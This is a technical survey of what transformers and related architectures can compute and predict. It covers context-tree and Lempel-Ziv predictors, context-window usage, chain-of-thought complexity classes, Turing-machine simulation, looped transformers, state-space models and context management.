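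They also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better on every hidden Markov model, if a conjecture about random constraint problems is true. In the source they construct, each symbol represents a variable with a hidden value of 0 or 1, or the opposite of such a variable. The source outputs a group of random symbols, followed by several parities of their values, and sometimes replaces the parities with random bits. An algorithm that predicted the parities well could distinguish them from random bits. Under the conjecture, every polynomial-time algorithm needs a number of groups that grows exponentially with the size of a group to do this. Researchers have proved this for some broad families of algorithms, but not for all. For small alphabets, the argument relies on a similar assumption, that learning a parity from noisy examples is hard.

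The obstacle is computation, not a lack of information in the data. A binary hidden Markov model with 1,024 states has about a million probabilities. If each takes a few dozen bits to describe, M's total extra loss is at most tens of millions of bits. M achieves this because it has no time limit. Training a transformer uses limited computation, so if the conjecture holds, the lower bound applies to transformers on these sources.

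Natural language appears to be much easier. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion weights progressively longer stretches of the preceding text until they confidently predicted the right next token. In documents with up to 7,000 tokens of preceding text, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75 to 80% of the predictions.

That figure probably understates the value of distant text. The experiment included only tokens that the models could predict correctly, and log loss depends on the whole distribution rather than just the top choice. When Vakilian and colleagues required the whole distribution to match the one produced from the full text, the models needed more context. Under the strictest criterion, many predictions needed nearly all of the text, especially in shorter documents.

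### Methods whose memory grows with the data

A predictor that counts what follows each context needs a fixed context length, or order. A low order misses long patterns, while a high order spreads the data over too many contexts. Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, avoids choosing one order by mixing all orders up to a maximum D. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes it as a Bayesian mixture over variable-order Markov sources, where the number of past symbols that matter depends on the context. For example, the next bit might depend only on the last bit if that was a 1, but on the last two if it was a 0. The contexts for this source are 1, 00 and 10.

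*Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) sets out the algorithm, which never has to list the trees. For each context s, it counts the symbols that followed s and computes E(s), the probability that a simple adaptive estimator gives to them. After a zeros and b ones, this estimator gives probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1) to another one. For binary data with equal weights, the algorithm then works from the longest contexts to the shortest, using

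P(s) = ½ E(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s),

where 0s and 1s are the context s with one older symbol added. The first term covers the possibility that older symbols don't matter, and the second covers the possibility that they do. At the maximum depth, P(s) is simply E(s). The value of P for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

This mixture gives a source with S contexts a weight of at least 2^−(2S−1), much as Solomonoff's gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. Estimating the probabilities adds at most ½ log₂(n/S) + 1 bits of loss per context over n symbols. For the source with three contexts, the total extra loss over a million symbols is at most about 36 bits.

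Like a transformer with a finite window, context tree weighting with a fixed maximum context length D misses dependencies that reach further back than its limit. In 1998 Willems removed this limit, letting contexts extend back to the start of the data. The extended method's loss per symbol approaches the lowest possible rate for every stationary ergodic source, but its memory has to grow with the sequence. A stationary ergodic source is one whose statistics don't change over time and show up in any single long sample.

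Lempel–Ziv compression also has no fixed order. The 1977 version replaces repeated text with a pointer that gives the distance back to the earlier occurrence and the length of the match. A code that uses L bits for a string corresponds to a predictor that gives it probability 2^−L, so code length and log loss are comparable. On the repeating block, Lempel–Ziv with unlimited memory uses somewhat more than 200,000 bits for the first copy. One pointer with a distance of 200,000 and a length of 1,800,000 then covers the other nine and takes less than 100 bits. The program gzip searches back only 32,768 bytes, so it fails on a repeating block of 40,000 random bytes because the previous copy is out of reach, as it is for a transformer with too short a window.

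On any infinite sequence, the loss per symbol of Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel's 1978 algorithm is eventually no higher than that of any given finite-state predictor, up to an amount that shrinks to zero. A transformer with a fixed window is a finite-state predictor, so this holds for every such transformer, including future ones. But it may take a sequence with far more symbols than the window has possible states. On texts of realistic length, large transformers predict far better than Lempel–Ziv.

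Information theorists call these methods universal because their extra loss per symbol goes to zero. This guarantee is weaker than a constant bound on the total extra loss, and it holds for a smaller class of sources than Solomonoff's. A short program prints the binary digits of π, so M's total loss on them is bounded. Methods that look for repeated contexts lose about one bit per digit, because the digits, as far as anyone has observed, have the same statistics as coin flips.

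### Current windows and how much of them models use

Context windows have grown about 500-fold since GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026). Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate in *You don't need long context* (2026) that *War and Peace* is 753,000 tokens long. In December 2026, Subquadratic released a model with a window of four million tokens. The company reports in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) that the model scored 92.6% at that length on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes finding planted facts and tracking variables.

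A model with a long window doesn't necessarily use all of it. *DYCP* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older model with a 128,000-token window, struggled with 25,000-token dialogues, especially when the relevant information came early. GPT-4.1 handled the same dialogues much more reliably.

More recent models still lose accuracy on some tasks as the input grows. The GraphWalks benchmark fills the context window with a list of links between nodes and asks questions about the resulting network. One task requires following links outward step by step from a starting node. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this task with inputs of 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the nodes that link directly to a given one. This suggests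 that it locates distant information well, and that much of the difficulty lies in combining many pieces of it.

Many practical tasks don't need a long window. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on software engineering, research questions and long documents, while frequently condensing the context, commonly to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens. Accuracy fell little or not at all. For three open models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000 tokens.

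Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small model to read chosen parts of a document and call copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On documents of more than 40,000 tokens in the OOLONG-synth benchmark, it did as well as GPT-5.4 with a million-token window. In both studies, the models could go back to material outside their current context, which the predictor in the repeating-block example cannot do.

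## Computing with chain of thought

A forward pass has a fixed depth, but a model can run many passes before it answers. In chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens, and later passes take them as input, as in ordinary text generation.

### Why written tokens add depth

In a model with 32 layers, one pass allows at most 32 successive rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. Attention to earlier positions doesn't add rounds, because layer 10 at one position reads only what layer 9 produced at the others. The top layer's output can return to the bottom of the network only as a written token, which enters the next pass at the first layer and can go through all 32 layers again. In the circuit description that Li and colleagues use, writing a result down resets its depth to zero. With 1,000 written tokens, a calculation can go through 32,000 layers in sequence.

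A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 entries carries at most 16 bits from one step of a chain of thought to the next, while the vector it comes from has thousands of numbers. The model therefore has to split a calculation into steps whose results fit into tokens.

The product of a list of permutations is easy to compute in small steps. Suppose the list is "swap the first two objects, move the first to the end, swap the first two". Starting from ABCDE, the model writes BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. In each pass, it reads the last arrangement it wrote and the next permutation in the list, then looks up the result in a fixed table. A transformer that first writes the running products can therefore bring its loss on the final product close to zero.

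Written steps might also help simply because worked examples contain more to learn from. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues trained some models to predict the running product at every position of the list, without feeding those predictions back as input. These models were trained on the same worked steps as the models with chain of thought, but their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Only the models that received their earlier products as input solved the task well. For repeated squaring with a prime modulus below 1,000, one layer was enough when the model wrote out each result.

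### Simulating a Turing machine

The same idea extends to any program. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves. The transformer never overwrites earlier tokens, so it has to work out the tape's contents from this log of changes.

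For example, take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. Cells 1 to 3 of its tape contain 0, 1, 1, and the head starts at cell 3. The machine moves left, turning ones into zeros, until it finds a zero. It turns that zero into a one and goes back to the right.

| Step | Head at cell | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | return, 1, right |
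| 4 | 2 | 0 | return, 0, right |

To write the fourth token, the transformer needs the position of the machine's head. The head started at cell 3 and has moved left twice and right once, so it is at cell 2. An attention head can find the sum of the moves by averaging them over the earlier tokens. Another attention step compares the current position with the position of each earlier write and selects the most recent match. The match here is the second token, which wrote a 0, so the input's 1 in cell 2 is out of date. If no token has written to a cell, attention reads the input instead. The feed-forward step then looks up the machine's rule for the state "return" and the symbol 0.

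The averages cause a problem because averaging over i tokens gives the position divided by i, and i changes from token to token. Merrill and Sabharwal turn a number x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and scale it to length 1. The scaling removes the common denominator, and two of these vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if their numbers are equal. But for 999 and 1,000 the inner product is about 1 − 5 · 10⁻¹³, which neither 16-bit nor 32-bit arithmetic can distinguish from 1. The proof therefore lets precision grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. It also uses idealized attention that puts all its weight on the best matches, and a slightly generalized normalization inside each layer.

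If the simulated machine is universal, a single transformer can run whatever program the prompt contains. But like the predictor R, it doesn't weigh programs by how well they fit the data.

### What each number of steps allows

Which problems a transformer can solve with a chain of thought depends on how the chain's length grows with the input length n. The table gives Merrill and Sabharwal's results for yes-or-no problems. L is the class of problems a Turing machine can solve with working memory proportional to log n, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A regular language is a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognize in one pass.

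| Number of written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | only problems in L |
| proportional to n | every regular language, and everything a Turing machine solves in linear time |
| proportional to n² | also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

The simulation above shows that t tokens are enough to simulate t machine steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, using roughly (n + t)² steps, because it computes n + t passes and each attends to at most n + t tokens. A polynomial number of tokens therefore corresponds to a polynomial number of machine steps. The Turing machine can also save memory by storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else, which gives the upper bound L for chains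 of logarithmic length.

Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit: transformers with such short chains stay in TC0 if they use fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision. A circuit can check all possible chains in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. With two possible tokens there are only n chains of length log₂ n, so the circuit becomes n times wider but not deeper. Chains of length n would make it 2^n times wider.

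They also relate chain length to circuit size. For any polynomial T, a transformer with constant precision can evaluate a circuit of T(n) gates using a number of tokens proportional to T(n). Each token is the output of one gate. The position encoding, the vector that marks a token's position, also stores the type of the next gate and the numbers of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward step combines them. This construction needs vectors whose length grows with log n and a different set of position encodings for each input length n. The transformers in this theorem can therefore have answers built in for each length, like the circuit families that decide the halting problem, so they can solve problems outside P.

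Parts of this hierarchy rest on unproved conjectures, including the gain from linear chains at logarithmic precision, which depends on TC0 ≠ NC1. At constant precision the gain is proved, because a model that writes the running parity can compute the parity of a long string, which is impossible in a single pass. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves without any conjecture that longer chains keep adding power. For every well-behaved function r(n) that is at least n, and every ε > 0, transformers with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens can solve some problem that transformers with r(n) tokens can't, up to constant factors.

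The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. Combined with the simulations in both directions between Turing machines and transformers, the theorem implies that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ tokens than with t. A padding argument then narrows the gap. If n and n^1.01 tokens had the same power, applying this to inputs padded with blank symbols would show that n^1.01 and n^1.02 tokens also had the same power. Repeating this step would eventually show that n⁹ tokens had no more power than n, which contradicts the earlier result.

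A computer can read any memory address directly, but a Turing machine has to move its head there. As a result, t steps of a textbook algorithm can take about t² Turing machine steps, and a transformer that simulates the machine needs as many tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, avoid these extra steps. Their transformer records each write to memory as an address and a value, and uses attention to find the latest entry for the address it needs. Each instruction takes about w² tokens, where w is the number of bits in a memory word, or about w if the program doesn't multiply or divide. With 20-bit words and constant factors left out, a million instructions take 400 million tokens instead of a trillion.

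### Shorter windows and lower precision

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer needs the whole log in its context window, so the window has to be as long as the computation. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that a window as long as the Turing machine's memory is enough, even if the transformer's precision and number of weights stay constant. With a window proportional to s(n), where s(n) is at least the input length n, these transformers solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s(n).

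A Turing machine can simulate the model by storing the tokens in the window, calculating the next one, and deleting the oldest. For the other half of the proof, Li and Wang use a machine that Emil Post described in 1936, whose memory is a queue. At each step, it removes the symbol at the front and adds one at the back. A full context window works the same way, because the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. A single attention head in a single layer reads the oldest token, while the newest token supplies the machine's state. The machine returns symbols it will use again to the back of the queue, which keeps them in the window.

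This circulation uses extra tokens because moving the head in one direction takes one step of the queue, but moving it in the other can take a full rotation. Simulating t steps on s cells therefore takes up to about t · s tokens, so a million steps on 1,000 cells could take about a billion tokens. For longer inputs, only the position encoding has to change, so that it marks the new oldest position in the window.

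*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025), a later paper, reduces the number of tokens per machine step from s to s^c, where c can be made arbitrarily small by adding attention heads. It replaces the single queue with many queues of geometrically increasing length. Symbols close to the machine's tape head are in short queues, which cycle quickly, while the long queues hold distant symbols that the machine rarely uses. For a machine with two tapes and a transformer with 6,000 attention heads across all its layers, s^c is at most 2 for every window of up to 2^500 tokens.

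A model with a short window may still need a long chain of thought. Solving a Sokoban puzzle, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, takes only polynomial memory, but the number of steps probably grows faster than any polynomial. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real windows have a fixed length. With such a window, the theorem no longer gives a Turing-complete system unless the model can store information outside it.

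Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, replace idealized attention with ordinary softmax attention and round numbers as real hardware does. The vectors in their construction contain only −1, 0 and 1. Their inner products are therefore whole numbers, which keeps the best match's score clearly above the others regardless of the number of tokens. After each attention step, a feed-forward step rounds slightly inaccurate entries to the nearest of the three values. However, the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the number of computation steps. They estimate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens.

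They also analyze chains with summaries, in which the model occasionally writes out the tape, the state and the head positions, and then continues from this summary alone. If the stretch between two summaries is about as long as a summary, the context stays proportional to the memory s, and the total number of tokens stays proportional to the time t plus the length of the input. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer transformer to imitate a backtracking search on Sudoku puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens without summaries. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

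### From answers to probabilities

A predictor has to output probabilities, which theorems about yes-or-no problems don't cover. Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat the reasoning as part of the generated string and delete it afterwards. Many different strings can then leave the same answer y, and the probability of y is

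P(y) = Σ p(x), summed over all strings x that leave y once the reasoning is deleted,

where p(x) is the probability that the model generates x. They prove that transformers with chain of thought represent the same distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines, which choose their steps at random. The transformer makes a random choice by sampling a token, and the token records the choice for later passes. The proof needs precision that grows without limit, though only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

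An idealized transformer can therefore sample from Solomonoff's mixture M, even though no computer can evaluate M. M is the output distribution of a universal machine run on random coin flips. A probabilistic Turing machine can flip the coins and run the universal machine, and the transformer can imitate this process step by step, writing the flips and intermediate steps as hidden tokens. The visible text then has exactly the distribution M.

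Predicting the next bit of a given sequence x is much harder than generating a sample. It requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), where each term is a sum over all hidden chains that print that string. A sampled chain will almost always print something other than x. If M(x) is 2^−1,000, it takes about 2^1,000 samples on average to get a chain that prints x, and some chains never print anything.

Even when there is only one answer to predict, a single sampled chain doesn't give the model's probability for that answer. Suppose a model writes chain A with probability 0.6 and chain B with probability 0.4. After A it gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9, and after B a probability of 0.2. The model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.62, but someone who samples one chain sees either 0.9 or 0.2. If "yes" is correct, a prediction of 0.62 has a loss of 0.69 bits, while the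 prediction after one sampled chain has an average loss of 1.02 bits. Because the logarithm is concave, the average loss after one sampled chain is never lower than the loss of the full sum.

Averaging the predictions from many sampled chains brings the result closer to the sum, as long as those chains contribute most of the probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 chains of 1,000 tokens, so a sample may miss rare chains that matter to the sum. If the model's reasoning is deterministic, as with the running products, there is only one chain, and the sample includes it.

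A model can also use its chain of thought to do the averaging. For the nine coins, it could write down the nine weights, update them after each toss, and calculate the mixture's prediction from them. An ordinary program can do this, so a transformer that simulates Turing machines can too. The same approach works for a hidden Markov model with a modest number of states, but not for the mixture of all programs, because no finite calculation gives its exact predictions.

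### The argument from a fixed cost per token

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain complexity. They start from the number of operations attention takes, which is about N² · d for N tokens represented by vectors of length d, whatever the tokens are. For instance, a Llama model with about 3 billion weights performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token input. They conclude that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n < N that takes n³ steps or more, the model will unavoidably "hallucinate". They also count correct answers reached by accident as hallucinations.

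The premise is correct for a single pass, and the theory of shallow circuits gives a stronger limit because it restricts the number of successive steps as well as the total. But the argument compares the computation in one pass with the computation required for a whole task. A model that writes T tokens runs T passes, and attention takes about (N + T)² · d operations in total. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a chain of 10,000, this is about 10,000 times as many operations as for the prompt alone. Sikka and Sikka's first example is listing all strings of a given length. The list can be exponentially long, but the model runs at least one pass for each token in it.

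Their example of matrix multiplication is within the limit for even one pass. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, which circuits in TC0 can compute.

Sikka and Sikka's proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems require more than a given amount of time. A particular problem isn't necessarily one of them just because a familiar method for solving it is slow. They note that checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every other route takes about 10^17 comparisons. A 1962 method by Michael Held and Richard Karp needs only about 400 million operations. Every known exact method becomes impractical on any computer when the number of cities is large.

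Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, escape the limit, but they offer this as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They give two reasons: each step still does the same bounded amount of computation, and the number of reasoning tokens is far smaller than many complex tasks would need. The simulation of Turing machines shows that the bound on each step is not itself a barrier. A task that takes a Turing machine n³ steps takes about n³ tokens, or a million for n = 100, and no single pass has to do more than one step. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than a single model. Each of those models does the same amount of computation per token, so their argument gives no reason to think that one model running more passes could not gain in the same way.

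A limit on the number of tokens matters both in practice and in theory. In a study by Apple researchers, reasoning models failed on large versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that has to write them all out needs more than a million tokens, even though the program that generates the moves is only a few lines long. In theory, a transformer that may write at most 100,000 tokens before each prediction still runs a constant number of passes, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, it will also eventually fail as lists of permutations get longer.

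## Repeating layers and carrying a recurrent state

A chain of thought adds serial computation, but each step passes on only a token of about 16 bits. Two other designs keep intermediate results as vectors. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. A recurrent model stores a state vector and updates it with every token it reads.

### Looping a block of layers

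Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights and only eight distinct layers. The first two layers turn the tokens into vectors e. A block R of four layers then updates another set of vectors s, which start out random:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r.

The last two layers turn the final vectors into next-token probabilities. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers. R receives e again in every loop, which helps the result depend on the input rather than on the random starting state. Looping reduces the number of weights the model needs, but every loop still takes computation. R has about 1.5 billion weights, so 32 loops take about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights.

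A model that always runs 32 loops is still a transformer of fixed depth, so it stays in TC0. Going further requires the number of loops to grow with the input. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that about log₂ n loops are enough to compute the product of n permutations, or to recognize any regular language, with the same weights at every length. Each loop multiplies permutations in pairs, like the circuit of logarithmic depth. The repeated block has eight layers because the same weights must compute in each loop which positions to combine, and nine more layers follow the last loop. A list of a million permutations takes 20 loops, or 169 layers in total.

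A looped transformer can also determine whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, using a number of loops that grows logarithmically with the number of points. After k loops, it has computed, for every pair of points, whether a path of at most 2^k links leads from the first to the second. The next loop doubles this length by checking whether the first point can reach some midpoint that can reach the second. The construction uses one filler token for each combination of two endpoints and a midpoint, so 100 points require a million filler tokens, along with seven loops and 32 layers in total.

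A chain of thought with log n tokens, by contrast, stays in TC0. A loop updates the vectors at every position at once, while a written token adds only a few bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers on products of up to 1,024 even permutations of five objects. Each doubling of the number of permutations required about 4.8 more layers. Each doubling of a six-layer model's width helped much less, letting it handle only about seven more permutations.

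### From TC0 to TC^d

TC^d is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve using TC0's gates and depth proportional to (log n)^d. Merrill and Sabharwal prove in their work on padding that, for every d ≥ 1, transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and on the order of (log n)^d loops solve exactly the problems in TC^d. Filler tokens alone leave a transformer in TC0, but combined with loops they give it room to evaluate many gates at once.

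In one direction of the proof, each loop adds a constant number of levels to the equivalent circuit, so (log n)^d loops give a depth proportional to (log n)^d. In the other direction, the transformer must simulate any circuit family in the class, which requires first computing the circuit's design for inputs of length n. A program with logarithmic memory can produce this design, and such a program has only polynomially many possible configurations. Logarithmically many loops can determine whether the program reaches a given configuration by checking for a path in the graph of configurations. The remaining loops evaluate the circuit level by level.

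Svete and colleagues extend the result to softmax attention and show that constant precision gives AC^d, the corresponding class without majority gates. Precision matters less with looping than at fixed depth, because AC^(d+1) contains TC^d. For example, a constant-precision transformer can't compute parity at fixed depth, but it can with filler and log n loops.

Together, these classes make up NC, the problems that a parallel machine with polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time (at most some power of log n). NC lies inside P, and most complexity theorists believe that P is larger, though nobody has proved it. A circuit given in the input may contain a chain of gates almost as long as the input itself. If P is larger than NC, no general shortcut can evaluate every such circuit in polylogarithmically many loops. For a million tokens, (log₂ n)² is about 400, far fewer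 than the number of levels such a chain can have. Polynomially many loops would be enough for all of P, as is a polynomially long chain of thought, but the computation would no longer be fast on a parallel machine.

### When to stop looping

In these theorems, the length of the input determines the number of loops. A language model needs a different rule, because a long prompt can have an easy next token. Geiping and colleagues stop looping when the KL divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005. This divergence is the average extra log loss from using one prediction when the other gives the true probabilities. On a conversation benchmark, the rule lowered the model's score only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

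Two loops can agree before a calculation is complete. A transformer that multiplies permutations in pairs might give every answer the same probability until the last loop, and a rule that stops when two loops agree would then stop it after the second. A rule with a fixed maximum number of loops also leaves the model at fixed depth.

### Recurrent and state-space layers

A classical recurrent network computes a new state from the old state and the current token:

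hᵢ = σ(A hᵢ₋₁ + B xᵢ),

where σ is a nonlinear function. Reading n tokens therefore takes n successive steps, even with a single layer, and one layer is enough to imitate any finite-state machine. But the steps are hard to run in parallel, which makes training on long texts slow. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba leave out σ and use

hᵢ = Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ xᵢ.

Each state is then a sum of earlier inputs, each multiplied by a product of matrices, and a computer can calculate these sums in parallel.

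This parallelism limits what the models can compute. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba with logarithmic precision are in TC0, like transformers. In S4, the matrix A is the same at every step, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own product of numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither model can track five objects through an arbitrarily long list of permutations.

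Merrill and colleagues describe two changes that remove this limit. The first puts a nonlinear function back into each update, which makes training hard to parallelize again. The second lets the token select a full matrix instead of a diagonal one. The state can then hold the five objects as five numbers, and the model applies each permutation by multiplying the state by the matrix that rearranges them. A computer can still multiply the matrices in pairs, in logarithmic depth.

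In experiments with products of even permutations, one layer of either modified design was enough at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists. They also needed more layers for a 60-element group whose products TC0 circuits can compute, so the theorem doesn't explain all of their difficulty.

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some attention layers, which can still look up exact tokens in the window. Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) uses Mamba-2 layers, whose matrices are diagonal, so the TC0 limit applies to the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a variant in the same proportion. Gated DeltaNet's matrix, which isn't diagonal, is α(I − βkkᵀ), where the token determines the numbers α and β and the unit vector k. With α = 1, β = 2 and a suitable k, it swaps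 two entries of the state. But these models keep β between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 the same k replaces both entries with their average, which erases their order.

### What a state of fixed size can hold

A recurrent state can carry information past any window. One bit can store the parity of everything read so far, and a 64-bit counter could track the growing runs of zeros in 1 0 1 00 1 000 … for longer than any computer will run.

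The state's size is still fixed, so the model is a finite-state machine. A state of a million 16-bit numbers holds at most 16 million bits. If a source repeats a random block of 20 million bits, a purely recurrent model with this state loses at least 4 million bits on average on every copy. Every such model also eventually fails on the growing runs, as a finite window does, because it must return to an earlier state during any run with more zeros than it has states.

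A recurrent state also does not give the model more time for a difficult symbol, because it adds one update per token read, however much computation the next symbol requires.

### Measured returns to extra loops

Geiping and colleagues trained their model on about 800 billion tokens, with a random number of loops that averaged about 32, and measured its log loss with up to 64. When it wrote out its reasoning, the model solved 34.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with 32 loops and none with one loop. After 180 billion tokens of training, it had solved 9.0%, compared with 1.8% for an otherwise identical model that passed through the block only once. The two models had the same number of weights and the same training data, but the looped model did far more arithmetic per token.

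The loops didn't replace written reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports that when the prompt suppressed written steps, the model was less accurate than when it wrote them, even with extra loops. Great depth doesn't ensure broad ability either. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that the model scores near chance on the harder benchmarks MMLU-Pro and MATH500.

To find out what a loop is worth compared with a real layer, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with nearly equal computation per token at any given width. All passed their input through 20 layers. The ordinary models had 20 distinct layers. The others repeated a block two, four or eight times, with two separate layers before it and two after it. They fitted the loss to

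L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^−α + B D^−β,

where N₁ is the number of weights used once, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of passes through it and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. If φ were 1, a block repeated r times would be worth r distinct blocks. If φ were 0, repeating it would add nothing.

The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four passes through a block are equivalent to about 1.9 distinct blocks. A model with 410 million weights and four passes matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. With equal training computation, its architecture had a loss about 0.07 to 0.12 bits per token higher than the ordinary one. The gap remained in a run with about 20 times as much computation.

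These figures compare models of equal depth, so they measure how much sharing weights hurts performance but not how much extra depth helps. The exponent also depends on the design. It fell to 0.38 when training sent its error signal back through only the later loops, a shortcut that Geiping and colleagues also used, and rose to 0.65 with two parallel streams of information between loops. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between the architectures on reasoning tasks.

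A coding model with 7 billion weights worked best with one extra loop, meaning two passes through the repeated layers. In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained versions with one to four passes, using 18 trillion tokens, and tested each with the number of passes it was trained with. Their tests included SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix.

| Passes through the block | SWE-bench Verified | Average of ten benchmarks |
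|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 34.3% |

Unlike an ordinary looped model, this one runs its loops in parallel to save time, so each later loop receives the previous loop's result for the preceding token instead of the current one. The newest token therefore gets no more successive computation than in a model without loops. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute much of the decline to this offset, which does about the same harm with every loop while the gains from looping shrink.

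### More loops than in training

A model can also become less accurate when it runs more serial loops than it learned to use. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Ouro-1.4B, which was designed for four loops, on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy fell from 67.4% with four loops to 55.1% with eight.

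In small looped transformers that added four-digit numbers, they traced the problem to where each layer normalizes its vectors (rescales them to a standard size). If the layer rescales only the input to each step, every loop adds to the state, which grows until the answers fail. If it rescales the sum as well, the state stays bounded but often settles on a wrong answer.

The remedy penalizes loops that amplify small changes in the state, which makes the state more likely to settle at a fixed point, where further loops leave it unchanged. With this penalty, the addition model stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran. Ouro improved to 74.2% with four loops but still fell to 65.6% with eight. A model at a fixed point is like a program that has halted, in that it keeps its finished answer but does no further work.

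Many tokens don't benefit from even a second pass. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted an ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights into looped models by further training. The models with standard looped designs did worse on competition mathematics than an ordinary model given the same training and the same computation at test time. In one of these designs, the second pass left the loss almost unchanged on 52% of tokens and noticeably raised it on another 22%.

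You et al. then trained a small network to predict after each pass whether another would reduce the loss. The ordinary model's average accuracy across ten benchmarks was 37.7%. A looped model that always made two passes reached 39.4% with twice the computation per token. With the learned stopping rule and a maximum of two passes, the looped model reached 40.6% with 21% more computation per token than the ordinary model.

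## External memory and the management of the context

Software around a model can give it memory that grows with the task by keeping text outside the context window, choosing what the model reads next and saving what the model writes. What the whole system can compute depends heavily on how this software works.

### What the completeness proofs let grow

In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) divide a deployed language model into three fixed parts: the transformer, a decoding rule that picks a token from its output, and a context manager that selects the text that enters the context window next. The window has a fixed length, but the context manager may store a string of any length outside it.

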